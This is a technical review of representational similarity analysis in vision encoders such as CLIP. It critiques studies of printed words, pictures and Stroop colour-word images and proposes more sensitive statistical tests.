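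An image encoder's activations contain no measurement noise, so the noise ceiling is 1 for a study that is only about the exact images it used. But most studies are about a word such as "dog" in general, and a table made from 12 renderings and ten photographs is only an approximation, because other fonts or photographs would give a somewhat different table.

The researcher can estimate how much the word table varies with the choice of renderings by splitting them into two random halves, computing a table from each and correlating the two. The same procedure works for the photographs. A table computed from half the images is less stable than one computed from all of them, so a correlation of r between halves implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full table. If the correlation is 0.60 between the word halves and 0.80 between the picture halves, the full tables have reliabilities of 0.75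 and 0.89, and the ceiling for their correlation is about √(0.75 × 0.89), or 0.82. An observed correlation of 0.41 would be half that ceiling. This estimate of the ceiling is approximate for rank correlations, and it covers only new renderings and photographs of the same items.

### High correlations from confounded stimuli

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two systems can have very similar tables even though they process their inputs differently. They placed birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles in an invented space with two features and defined two artificial systems. The similarity of two objects depended on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between their directions from the origin in the other.

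For a set of birds and bicycles, objects that were close in distance were also close in angle, and the two systems' tables were highly correlated. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. For dogs and aeroplanes, this was no longer true, and the correlation was low even though neither system had changed. They call this dependence on the chosen stimuli a modulation effect.

The same could happen with words and pictures. Suppose all the animals in a study have short names and appear on grass, while all the vehicles have long names and appear on roads. An encoder that groups words by width and photographs by background would produce well-matched tables without linking any word to its object. Dujmović and colleagues point out that removing known confounds by regression may not be enough, because the researcher may not know which confound is producing the match.

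The objection applies mainly to conclusions about mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar layouts, which are all that the correlation measures. For CLIP, however, the reason for the match also matters, since a layout that follows word width is no evidence about meaning. Study design offers the best protection against such confounds. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) recommends manipulating images in theoretically motivated ways, and balanced word lengths and spelling neighbours do this. Repeating the analysis with a second, independently chosen word list also helps, because an accidental confound is unlikely to recur.

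The philosophical paper *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures of similarity pick out different correspondences between a network and the brain, and that nothing settles which measure is relevant. Cosine similarity is the natural choice at CLIP's output, but the earlier layers have no natural choice, so a result there deserves less trust if it depends on the measure used.

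### Centred kernel alignment

Many studies of neural networks use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead of correlating dissimilarities. The researcher centres each set of activations and computes the dot product of every two items. If K holds these values for the pictures and L for the words, the linear version of CKA is:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

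The sums run over the whole tables, so CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. It is closely related to RSA, but it uses the values themselves instead of their ranks, includes each item's similarity to itself, and cannot be negative.

These differences matter with few items. If the activations in the four-item example have length 1, one can calculate CKA from the cosine dissimilarities. It is 0.99 for the words arranged by meaning and 0.54 for those arranged by spelling, although the spelling table had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the pictures. The 0.54 is below the average of 0.66 over all 24 orders of the spelling table, though on its own it could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

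Gröger and colleagues studied this baseline in general and found that CKA between unrelated activations grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider networks look more alike. The 24-word design with CLIP's 512-number embeddings has a ratio of about 21, far above the highest ratio of 8 in their comparison of vision and language models. They argue that measures built from all pairwise distances, including RSA, can have a similar bias. However, the average rank correlation over all possible orders of the items is exactly zero, because each pair in one matrix is equally likely to be matched with any pair in the other. Shuffling is still necessary to measure how far chance correlations spread around zero.

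#### Searching through the layers

RSA is fully subject to another bias that Gröger and colleagues describe, which comes from searching for the best layer. Comparing word tables from 12 blocks with picture tables from the same 12 blocks gives 144 correlations, and the highest will look impressive even if all of them are due to chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which leads to higher maxima. To correct for this, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer, records the highest correlation, repeats the process with new shuffles, and compares the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima.

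Both biases can change a study's conclusion. Earlier work had found that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues re-examined this with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability was 0.86 before they corrected for chance and 0.45 afterwards. For a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

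Nearest-neighbour overlap can also be used to compare words with pictures. For each item, the researcher finds the k words nearest to its name and the k pictures nearest to its picture, then counts how many items appear in both lists. With n items, the share of each list expected to match by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of the network's width. For 24 items and three neighbours each, that is 3/23, or 13%.

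## The 2022 study of words printed on pictures

Lemesle and colleagues were the first to use RSA to test whether CLIP represents printed words the way it represents pictures. They presented the study in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and tested image encoders that OpenAI had released the year before. Much of the study concerns label switching, in which printing a word on a picture changes CLIP's classification of the picture. The team used dissimilarity matrices to look for the cause. They concluded that the image encoder does not use a shared representation for word meanings and pictures, which is a broader claim than their data support.

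### The images and the four conditions

The team used 274 pictures and 150 words. Twelve words name broad categories, such as "animal" and "furniture", and 138 name basic ones, such as "dog". They printed every word on every picture in red letters across the centre, which gave 41,100 images. Only 3,288 of these carry a broad word, and 37,812 carry a basic one.

CLIP classified the images in two tasks, one with broad labels and one with basic labels. Combined with the two kinds of printed word, this gave four conditions. If "dog" is printed on a picture of a chair, CLIP can label the image "dog" in the basic task. The broad task has no "dog" label, so the only label that matches the word is "animal".

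The design comes from picture-word interference experiments on people. Lemesle and colleagues wanted to know whether related words interfere more than unrelated ones in CLIP, as they do in people. A high switching rate alone would not show this.

### How often the label changed

When the printed word was at the same level as the labels, CLIP changed its answer for 92.77% of images in one condition and 73.97% in the other. When the levels differed, it changed its answer for 41.24% and 28.29%.

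The lower pair of rates is more interesting, because CLIP could not pick the label that repeated the printed word. But any lettering would have changed some labels. Two pseudowords derived from "animal" changed 27% and 28% of labels, about as many as real words did in the weakest condition. This comparison is rough, since it uses only two pseudowords and switching rates depend on which labels are available. Still, a rate of 28.29% is not by itself evidence that CLIP used the words' meaning.

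When a printed word changed the label given to a picture, Lemesle and colleagues also examined whether the new label was consistent with the word. If "dog" on a chair changes the answer from "furniture" to "animal", the new label matches the word. If the answer becomes "vehicle", the lettering probably just interfered with recognizing the picture. With 12 broad labels, a random switch would match the word about one time in eleven. In its post about the study, the Flowers team reports a strong bias towards the category of the written word, so interference alone does not explain the results.

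Switching rates also depend on the prompt, the sentence that surrounds each label. Changing the prompt can change which label scores highest, but it does not affect the image encoder's embeddings or the dissimilarity matrices computed from them.

### Whether related words change more labels

To test for an effect of meaning, the team compared the images whose labels had switched with those whose labels had not, looking at similarity in both meaning and spelling. They measured similarity in meaning with word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. They concluded that the effect of a word does not depend on how its meaning relates to the picture.

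The Flowers team takes this as a sign that CLIP processes the meanings of pictures and words differently from how people do. That would follow if a shared representation made related words change more labels, but it need not, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose a picture of a dog contributes a vector of length 1 to the embedding, and a printed word contributes a vector of length a. In the intermingled arrangement, a word and the picture it names have the same direction, and the text encoder gives the label that direction too. Let s be the cosine similarity between the directions for the picture's category and the word's. If the word is "cat", the embedding's dot product with each label is:

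"dog": 1 + as

"cat": a + s

The second minus the first is (a − 1)(1 − s), so the label switches to "cat" whenever a is greater than 1, however similar cats and dogs are. The word "table" would need the same strength to switch the label. An encoder with a completely shared representation could therefore show no effect of meaning on label switching.

If each label lies halfway between the word and the picture it names, the result is the same for matching layouts but changes for a letters-only layout. If the printed words have nothing in common, the scores in the letters-only layout are proportional to 1 for "dog" and a + s for "cat", so the label switches to "cat" when a exceeds 1 − s. The table uses a similarity of 0.6 between dogs and cats and 0.1 between dogs and tables.

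| Arrangement | "Cat" on a dog | "Table" on a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Intermingled | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Matching layouts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Letters only | 0.4 | 0.9 |

*Strength a printed word needs, relative to the picture, to take over the label*

In this example, a related word is more effective only in the letters-only arrangement, because a picture of a dog already gives some support to the label "cat", while the word "cat" gives none to the label "dog". The absence of an effect of meaning on switching is therefore poor evidence against a shared representation, and an effect would have been poor evidence for one.

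Real encoders are more complicated than the simplest model. There are many labels, and one between "dog" and "cat" could score higher than both. A word's strength also varies from picture to picture. But inferring separate representations from the word2vec result would require a specific argument about CLIP, and the simplest model does not provide one.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that CLIP's labels record only which answer had the highest similarity, while the main effect in people is a short delay, and they usually still name the picture correctly. The correct label's lead over the printed one would be a closer counterpart to the delay. In the intermingled example with a = 0.8, CLIP's label is "dog" whether the printed word is "cat" or "table", but the cosine similarity of "dog" is 0.05 higher than that of "cat" and 0.13 higher than that of "table". The related word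 interferes more, as it does in people, even though neither word changes the label.

### The dissimilarity matrices

For the RSA, Lemesle and colleagues calculated the cosine dissimilarity between the embeddings of 156 pictures, first without words and then with the same word on every picture. They also computed dissimilarity matrices for VGG-19 and ResNet-152, two photograph classifiers with no comparable training in matching print to text. These classifiers are an imperfect reference because their matrices compare class scores rather than embeddings.

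Without words on the pictures, CLIP's matrix had category blocks, meaning that pictures from the same category had low dissimilarities. With a word on every picture, the dissimilarities fell, but the blocks remained and looked much the same whether the word was "animal" or "person".

An appendix reports a between-condition matrix, which could show whether printing "animal" on a picture of a chair makes its representation more similar to those of plain animal pictures in particular. The team found no such category-specific similarity. They also found weaker effects for pseudowords than for real words, and the same overall pattern in other CLIP image encoders.

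They inferred from these results that the encoder represents words and pictures separately. The abstract says only that the findings suggest this about CLIP's visual processing, but the Flowers team's post states that CLIP has no common representation of language and vision. For example, it says that the written word "dog" and a picture of a dog have different representations.

### Why the surviving blocks do not settle it

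As derived earlier, adding the same vector to every picture's representation can lower the dissimilarities while leaving the category blocks in place, whether or not that vector points towards pictures of animals.

The similarity between the "animal" and "person" matrices is probably weak evidence against a shared representation, because the earlier four-picture example suggests that such a representation would produce only a small difference between them. Both words refer to living things, so they may push the embeddings in similar directions. "Animal" and "furniture" would make a sharper contrast. One advantage of "person" is that it has six letters, like "animal", so the two words hide similar amounts of the picture.

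Lemesle and colleagues describe the matrices but report no correlation between them and no significance test. A rank correlation between the plain matrix and the "animal" matrix would measure how much of the pattern remains when the lettering is added. Correlating the "animal" and "person" matrices would measure how alike they are, and comparing the block averages could reveal a difference too small to see. Shuffling the pictures would show whether such a difference was larger than expected by chance. Without these figures, "the blocks look alike" could mean that the matrices are almost identical or that they differ modestly but systematically.

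The category blocks indicate that CLIP's encoder keeps information about the pictured object in its output even when a printed word strongly affects the label. The Flowers team raises the possibility that a model is biased towards language and ignores the picture. If CLIP had done so at this stage, images carrying the same word would have had nearly identical embeddings, and there would have been no category blocks.

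### How much the between-condition matrix rules out

The between-condition matrix is the stronger evidence because comparing lettered pictures with plain ones can show which direction a word moves them. It counts against a simple form of intermingling, in which printing "animal" on a chair has the same effect as adding a large picture of an animal. That would move the chair much closer to animals, a change that should be visible without statistics.

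A weaker common component could easily be missed. Lemesle and colleagues do not report centring the embeddings, and all their lettered images contain red print that the plain pictures lack. As with images of words alone, a large component from the lettering could hide a match in meaning.

Suppose the embedding has one dimension each for animals, furniture and lettering. A picture of a dog with no word on it is embedded as (1, 0, 0), and a similar picture of a chair as (0, 1, 0). Printing the word "animal" on a picture adds (0.5, 0, 5), and printing "furniture" adds (0, 0.5, 5). Each added vector shares a component with the pictures the word describes, but is mostly lettering.

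| Image | Dissimilarity to plain dog | Dissimilarity to plain chair |
|---|---|---|
| Chair with "animal" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chair with "furniture" | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The chair with "animal" on it is still closer to the plain chair than to the dog, so that row alone shows no movement towards animals. The effect appears only in a comparison of the two rows, where changing "furniture" to "animal" lowers the dissimilarity to the dog by 0.10 and raises that to the chair by 0.09. These changes could be hard to see on a colour scale from 0 to 1 in a table of real and varied pictures.

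This problem is more likely because, according to the study's abstract, the representation of the word strongly dominates in CLIP for lettered images.

Broad words may also make the test harder. People probably caption a picture of a dog with "dog" more often than "animal", so CLIP's training would have linked such pictures less strongly to "animal". A between-condition matrix with basic words like "dog" might show an effect that one with broad words doesn't. It would need several pictures of each object so that the result didn't depend on a single photograph.

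### A more sensitive test on the same images

The study's design allows a better comparison without new pictures. For each picture, a researcher can subtract the embedding of the version with "furniture" from that of the version with "animal". This largely cancels the picture's contribution and whatever the two words have in common. In the example, it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0). Subtracting the plain chair from the plain dog gives (1, −1, 0), which points in the same direction, for a cosine of 1. If the words had contributed only lettering and spelling, the two differences would be at right angles and the cosine would be zero.

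One pair of words is not enough to rule out chance, and "furniture" is also longer than "animal" and hides more of the picture. The researcher could instead use every broad word that has a matching group of pictures:

1. Average the embeddings of all the images that carry a given word, so that each word has one vector based on the same pictures.
2. Subtract the average of these word vectors from each of them. This removes what all the words share but keeps the differences between them.
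3. Average the plain pictures within each category, and centre these category vectors in the same way.
4. Compare each word with its own category and with the other categories.
5. Shuffle the words among the categories to find out how large the advantage of the matching pairs would be by chance.

The centring in step 2 is safe because the average covers several words, not just "animal". In step 3, it would be better to exclude the pictures used as backgrounds from the category averages, so that no picture appears on both sides of the comparison. For instance, half of the 274 pictures could serve as backgrounds and the other half could be used for the averages.

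A positive result would contradict the claim that nothing is shared, but it would be consistent with both matching layouts and intermingling. The study has no images of the words alone, so it doesn't directly measure the dissimilarity between the written word "dog" and a picture of a dog, which is the example in the Flowers team's post.

The matrices also come only from the encoder's output. That is enough for studying wrong labels, but not for drawing general conclusions about CLIP's visual processing, because the encoder could combine words and pictures in one layer and separate them in a later one.

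### How later papers use the result

The study best supports the claims that printed words strongly affect CLIP's answers while the embedding still reflects the picture, and that any movement towards pictures of the category the word names is too weak to stand out in an uncentred matrix. It does not settle whether words and pictures share a smaller component or have matching layouts. Other authors have mostly cited the study's broader conclusion.

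In 2026, Karki and colleagues summarised the study as showing that CLIP does not share word meanings with its image representations, and that word form dominates. They grouped it with a 2025 paper by Wang and Ma, who found that differences in meaning appear only in an encoder's final layers and attributed most of the improvement there to telling spellings apart. Karki and colleagues did not reanalyse the study's matrices, but in their own experiments they found a link between words and pictures in CLIP's deepest layers.

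Both sides have cited *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, a 2022 paper by Materzyńska and colleagues. The Flowers team calls the paper's results consistent with separate representations, while Karki and colleagues cite it as evidence that an encoder can connect written words with their meanings. The abstract partly supports both readings. It reports that CLIP's image encoder can match an image of a word with natural images of the scene the word describes, but also that the encoder is good at matching nonsense words, which suggests that it processes letters separately from meaning. Neither finding establishes how the pictures and words in the 2022 matrices are related, because an encoder can match a word to the right picture while keeping all words at a distance from all pictures.

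The other recent papers on printed words do not draw on the 2022 study. Teker and colleagues, who used RSA on colour words in CLIP, do not cite it, and Gjølbye and colleagues do not discuss it in their review of related work. Yet the Gjølbye method subtracts a control image and centres the word vectors, two steps that would have made the 2022 comparison more sensitive. None of these papers responds to the original inference or repeats the analysis with the missing statistics. The Flowers team's post links to the study's code, and the main analysis needs only a few thousand images and one pass through the encoder for each.

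## The 2026 study of colour words and ink colours

Colour words allow a simpler test than the names of objects, because a researcher can print a word in a colour other than the one it names. Teker and colleagues used such images in October 2026 to test CLIP and seven other models. They also computed dissimilarity matrices for CLIP and concluded that it represents the printed word more strongly than the ink colour. This is probably correct, but the matrices are weak evidence for it. The study also does not establish whether CLIP's representation of the word "red" has anything in common with its representation of the colour red.

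### The Stroop task

The images come from a task that the psychologist J. R. Stroop published in 1935, in which people name the ink colour of colour words printed in other colours. The task resembles picture-word interference, with ink colour in place of a picture. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), people in the original experiment took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words and 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. The ink colour made no difference when they read the words. Children who cannot yet read show little interference.

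Goh and colleagues had already tried the task on CLIP in 2021. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) repeated it on a much larger scale, with 495,000 images. On a white background, CLIP gave the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the printed colour name for 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the ink colour for only 2.35% and the background colour for 38%. But CLIP correctly named the colour of a coloured shape on a coloured background 83% of the time, so it can recognise colours when there is no word in the image.

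### Words and inks in eight models

Teker and colleagues printed ten colour words in each of ten inks on a white background. The word and the ink match in 10 of these 100 images and conflict in the other 90.

CLIP received ten sentences such as "The text says RED" and ten such as "The text is written in red color", and the team scored the two sets separately. On the conflicting images, CLIP chose the right word 97.8% of the time and the right ink 20% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP-2 always chose the right word but chose the right ink only 5.6% of the time. CLIP's results were similar on a set of about 23,000 images with varied backgrounds and shades, at 99.5% for the word and 15.9% for the ink.

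The low ink scores do not show that the embeddings lack information about the ink. Every sentence about ink also contains a colour word, so an image of "RED" in blue ink can match "The text is written in red color" because both contain the word "red". Training a classifier to predict the ink from the embeddings would be a better test.

The other six models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Kosmos-2, LLaVA, GIT and Qwen2-VL) generate their answers as text. They also tended to answer with the printed word rather than the ink colour, but Qwen2-VL's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Across nine wordings, the share of its answers that named the ink ranged from 24% to 97%, and was highest for "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" Qwen2-VL's image encoder must therefore pass on enough information to identify the ink, even though the model often answers with the word.

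### Three matrices and two subtractions

For the RSA, Teker and colleagues used three sets of images: plain fields of colour, colour words in a single shade of grey, and colour words in coloured ink. They computed the cosine dissimilarity between CLIP's embeddings for every pair of images within a set. Each set gave a 10 by 10 matrix with 45 separate values.

They then subtracted the matrices to isolate the effects of the word and the ink:

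word effect = coloured words − colour fields

ink effect = coloured words − grey words

In the red-blue cell, for example, the word effect is the dissimilarity between the coloured words for red and blue minus the dissimilarity between a red field and a blue field. A positive value means that the two images are less alike with the words than without them.

The word effect was larger, with concentrated areas of high positive values, while the ink effect was more diffuse. The team took this as evidence that words are more salient than colours in CLIP's embedding space. They ran no significance test on the matrices. With only ten colours, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

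Teker and colleagues also do not say which ten of the hundred coloured words they used. The obvious choice is the ten whose ink matches the word, such as "RED" in red, because each row then stands for the same colour in all three matrices. If they used those, the RSA includes no image in which word and ink conflict, and any two coloured-word images differ in both word and ink.

### What the subtractions measure

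The team's conclusion depends on the word effect being larger than the ink effect. But both effects start from the matrix for coloured words, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

word effect − ink effect = grey words − colour fields

The average word effect is therefore larger than the average ink effect whenever the grey words differ more from each other than the colour fields do. Suppose red and blue have a dissimilarity of 0.30 as grey words and 0.15 as colour fields. If the coloured words have a dissimilarity of 0.35, the word effect is 0.20 and the ink effect is 0.05. If they have a dissimilarity of 0.50, the effects are 0.35 and 0.20. The difference between the effects is 0.15 in both cases, so it does not depend on the coloured words, which combine word and ink.

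The two subtractions also differ in how much they change. Going from a grey word to a coloured one changes only the ink colour, but going from a colour field to a coloured word adds letters, replaces most of the colour with white and confines the rest to thin strokes. The word effect therefore includes the effects of having any lettering and of having much less colour.

These extra changes could make the word effect either too large or too small. Lettering gives the coloured words a common component, which tends to lower their dissimilarities. This component can be very large. Goh and colleagues report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that two word images had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before they subtracted the average of 10,000 word images, and about 0.5 afterwards. But the colour fields are all blank, which lowers their dissimilarities too.

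The amount of colour probably matters as well. Teker and colleagues generated ten more realistic images, such as a green "STOP" sign and a red Wi-Fi icon labelled "CONNECTED". CLIP matched five of the ten to a description of the colour rather than a description of the word. The researchers chose these examples themselves, so the even split is not an estimate of how often CLIP favours colour, but it shows that the printed word does not always dominate.

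Brain researchers have long known about this problem with subtraction. Early studies subtracted the brain's response in one task from its response in another to isolate a single mental operation. *Mind the gap* explains that this requires "pure insertion", meaning that the two tasks differ in only one operation. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes a further assumption, that the operations do not influence each other.

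Cosine dissimilarity can violate that second assumption even in a very simple encoder. Suppose all the images share a component of length 1, each word adds its own component of length 2, and each ink adds its own component of length 1, with all these components at right angles to one another.

| | Colour fields | Grey words | Coloured words | Word effect | Ink effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine dissimilarity | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
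| Squared Euclidean distance | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

*Invented example with word components twice as long as ink components*

With cosine dissimilarity, the word effect is ten times as large as the ink effect, although the word components are only twice as long. The grey words are at 0.80 and the maximum in this example is 1, so the ink can add at most 0.20. Squared Euclidean distance gives 8 for the word and 2 for the ink, which are exactly their separate contributions. Subtracting cosine dissimilarities can therefore exaggerate a real difference.

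### Comparing words and inks without subtraction

The full set of 100 Stroop images, all with lettering on a white background, allows a fairer comparison. Of its 4,950 pairs, 450 have the same word in different inks, 450 have different words in the same ink, and 4,050 differ in both. If two images of the same word are usually more similar than two images in the same ink, the word has the greater influence on the embedding.

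In *A Representational Similarity Analysis of Cognitive Control during Color-Word Stroop*, Freund, Bugg and Braver (2021) analysed human brain scans in this way. Their main analysis used four words in four ink colours, which gave 16 images and 120 pairs. They built one model matrix for pairs with the same ink, one for pairs with the same word and one for pairs in which the word and ink conflicted in both images. They fitted these and a control matrix for pairs without conflict to the brain data in a single regression.

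Brain responses in the area that controls mouth movements clustered by ink colour, as expected when people say that colour aloud. Responses in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, clustered by word. This area responds mainly to simple features such as edges, so the clustering probably reflects the shapes of the letters. Letter shapes could also make CLIP's embeddings vary strongly with the word, even if its meaning had no effect.

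### Editing the embeddings

Teker and colleagues also tested whether they could change CLIP's choice by editing an image's embedding. To replace "RED" with "BLUE", they averaged the embeddings of all the images containing each word, keeping only the dimensions that varied little among those images. They then subtracted the "RED" vector from the image's embedding and added the "BLUE" vector. They counted the edit as successful if the new embedding was closer to the sentence about "BLUE" than to the sentence about "RED". For ink, they did the same with the average embedding of all the images in each colour.

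Editing the word succeeded for every pair of colours, while editing the ink succeeded for 36.7% of pairs. Rewording the ink sentences raised that rate to at most 41.1%. The word vectors averaged 6.36 in length and the ink vectors 2.99.

The lengths are more informative than the subtracted matrices. The appendix lists them by pair of colours, giving 5.38 for changing the word "red" to "blue" and 2.53 for changing the ink from red to blue, so they appear to be distances between two averages. If each average covers one word in all ten inks, or one ink with all ten words, differences in the other feature largely cancel out. All the images have lettering, so this comparison avoids the unequal steps in the subtractions. The lengths suggest that changing the word moves CLIP's embedding about twice as far as changing the ink.

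According to the main text, the averages cover all images with a given word or ink, but according to the appendix, they cover only images in which word and ink match. In matching images, "red" and red ink always occur together, so the two vectors would be identical. Their lengths differ, so the main text's description is more plausible.

The appendix also says that the team scaled the embeddings to length 1. Two averages of such embeddings cannot be more than 2 apart, so the lengths of 6.36 and 2.99 must come from unscaled embeddings. Adding a vector of length 6 to an embedding of length 1 would almost erase the original image, so it would be no surprise if CLIP then chose the new word. The success rates are more informative if the team edited the unscaled embeddings and rescaled them afterwards.

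The failures with ink are also hard to interpret, because success depends on both encoders. An edit might correctly change the ink colour in the embedding and still fail because the text encoder's vector for "written in blue color" does not point towards blue ink. The team's measure also compares the two sentences only after the edit, so an edit that moved the embedding most of the way towards the new ink would count as a failure.

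### Pseudowords and "zarp"

The team printed scrambled colour words such as "GRIV" in the ten inks to test whether the effect depends on a real word. CLIP gave the ink colour for 77.8% of 500 images. In another 9.8%, the string resembled the name of its ink colour, so the answer matched both. CLIP gave the colour whose name the string resembled, instead of the ink colour, in 5.6% and an unrelated colour in the rest.

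This result does not show that print needs a meaning to override ink, because the available labels were all colour names and none of them spelled "GRIV". When the team printed the invented word "zarp" in each of the ten inks and added "zarp" to the labels, CLIP chose it every time.

CLIP can therefore match a printed string to the same string in a label without having learned a meaning for it. This letter matching could explain much of its preference for words over ink colours, since the label "red" repeats the letters of the printed word "RED". Teker and colleagues conclude that the preference does not reflect semantic reasoning about colours. Their control supports only the narrower claim that letters alone can produce the preference, and meaning may still contribute when the word is real.

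Separating the effect of a word's meaning from that of its spelling would require printed words that suggest a colour without naming it. For example, a researcher could print "lemon" in blue ink and offer only colour names as labels. If "lemon" raised the score for "yellow" more than the similarly spelled "demon" did, that would be evidence of an effect of meaning.

### Testing words against colours

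The study does not compare words with pictured objects, so it cannot show whether an encoder represents the word "dog" similarly to a picture of a dog. However, a field of red depicts what the word "red" names, so researchers could use the study's images to test colour words for the arrangements described earlier.

To test whether the layouts match, the researcher would correlate the matrix for grey words with the matrix for colour fields instead of subtracting one from the other. Ten colours can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, which is enough for a shuffling test. The analysis would have to control for spelling, because "gray" and "green" start with the same two letters, as do "black" and "blue".

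Testing for intermingling requires a between-condition matrix that compares words printed in grey with colour fields. The word "gray" would have to be printed in another ink or left out, because grey lettering could make it resemble the grey field regardless of its meaning. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) used a related measure in generative models, the cosine similarity between Stroop images and reference colours at a given layer.

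Teker and colleagues list both vector lengths for four colour pairs, which show no sign of matching layouts. The distance between inks was smallest for orange and brown, at 2.09, and largest for pink and green, at 3.86, but the corresponding words were almost equally far apart, at 6.61 and 6.49. Across the four pairs, the rank correlation between ink distances and word distances is −0.2. Four pairs are far too few to rule out matching layouts, but the same calculation on all 45 pairs would be a useful first test.

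## Following words and pictures through the layers

Lemesle et al. and Teker et al. computed their matrices from the output of CLIP's image encoder. A test at the output cannot show whether the encoder links words and pictures in an earlier layer, or whether it has to recognise a word before linking it to a picture. Tests at every layer can help answer both questions.

Karki and colleagues ran the most complete series of such tests, using classifiers and similarity searches instead of dissimilarity matrices. They found a strong link between printed words and pictures in a CLIP model, but only in its deepest layers.

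### Training on pictures and testing on words

The team compared three encoders with about a billion parameters each: a CLIP-type model called MetaCLIP, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder. They chose models trained on the same data, so that differences would come mainly from the training method.

The photographs came from 143 classes of Caltech-256, a collection of labelled object pictures, and from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 50 photographs per class. The team also made images of the class names alone, with varied fonts, sizes and backgrounds.

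At every layer, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations for one kind of image and tested it on the other. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and picks the class with the highest score. For Caltech-256, they trained it on about 7,150 photographs and tested it on 143 word images, one per class. They also trained it on words and tested it on photographs, then averaged the two accuracies. For comparison, they ran tests with the same kind of image for training and testing.

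Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer classes, so they converted each accuracy into a gain over chance:

gain = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

Accuracy and chance are percentages. The gain is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 50% gives a gain of 0.50 with 143 classes, where chance is 0.7%, but only 0.33 with four classes, where chance is 25%.

### The order in CLIP

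In CLIP, the gain for recognising pictures rises steeply from about 0.4 of the network's depth, and the gain for recognising words follows at about 0.6. Transfer between words and pictures begins to rise noticeably only after 0.9, in roughly the last three of the model's 32 blocks. The order was the same for the ImageNet classes.

DINO and the masked autoencoder recognised both pictures and words well by 0.6 to 0.7 of their depth, but transfer between the two stayed near chance in every layer. An encoder can therefore recognise both well without linking them.

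Writing in the photographs is unlikely to explain much of CLIP's result. Karki and colleagues do not describe screening their photographs for writing, and a photograph that contains its own class name could produce transfer through the letters alone. However, DINO and the masked autoencoder also recognise printed words and could have used the same shortcut, yet both failed to transfer.

The order of the three rises does not prove that later steps depend on earlier ones. As Karki and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier shows what information can be extracted from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. Interventions inside the network are better evidence of use. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry information about printed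 words to the class token. These heads are in the latter half of CLIP's layers, which fits the rise in word recognition from 0.6. The patch tokens may therefore contain information about a word before the class token does, so the depth at which a word becomes recognisable can depend on which activation the researcher reads.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) is compatible with a late link between printed words and pictures inside the image encoder, although its result appears to show the opposite. The researchers studied Gemma 3, which answers typed questions about images, and generated images whose activations matched those of a typed word. When they matched activations at layer 1, another model that was told to look for an animal recognised about half of the images made for animal names. Layer 1 belongs to Gemma's language model,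 which receives an image only after a complete vision encoder has processed it, and the words were typed, not printed in an image.

### Matching without a classifier

Karki and colleagues repeated the comparison without training a classifier. They matched each word image to the photograph with the highest cosine similarity, and each photograph to the most similar word image. On Caltech-256, the success rate rose sharply in CLIP's deepest layers and stayed near chance in the other two encoders. Cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally, so the link in CLIP does not depend on a classifier learning which dimensions to use.

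They also tested short phrases, using synthetic scenes that showed 20 kinds of fruit in different numbers, sizes and arrangements. The encoder had to match each scene to a printed description such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" or "apple right of banana". CLIP scored well above chance in its deepest layers, although its scores were low overall. It did best on number and worst on direction. The team concluded that the link extends beyond the names of objects to properties such as number and size.

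Scoring above chance is weak evidence for that conclusion. There are 80 combinations of fruit and number, so random guessing is right about 1% of the time. An encoder that recognised the fruit but chose the number at random would be right 25% of the time. A better test would offer only descriptions of the same fruit.

The direction task has another problem, because its 1,520 descriptions include both "apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple", which fit the same scene. If only one of them counts as correct, a perfect encoder would still choose the wrong one about half the time. The low score for direction may therefore be due as much to the task as to CLIP.

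### Spelling and meaning in the last layers

Scores on tests of meaning can also improve because an encoder gets better at telling similar spellings apart. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) argue that this explains most of the improvement in later layers. They collected pairs of words that mean the same but look different, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, and tracked how the encoder represented them across layers. They also tracked the intrinsic dimension of its activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the activations vary.

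In later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose, but the rise came largely from separating words that look alike. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block. In a summary for general readers, Wang and Ma describe this block as the last few layers, which agrees well with the late transfer Karki and colleagues found.

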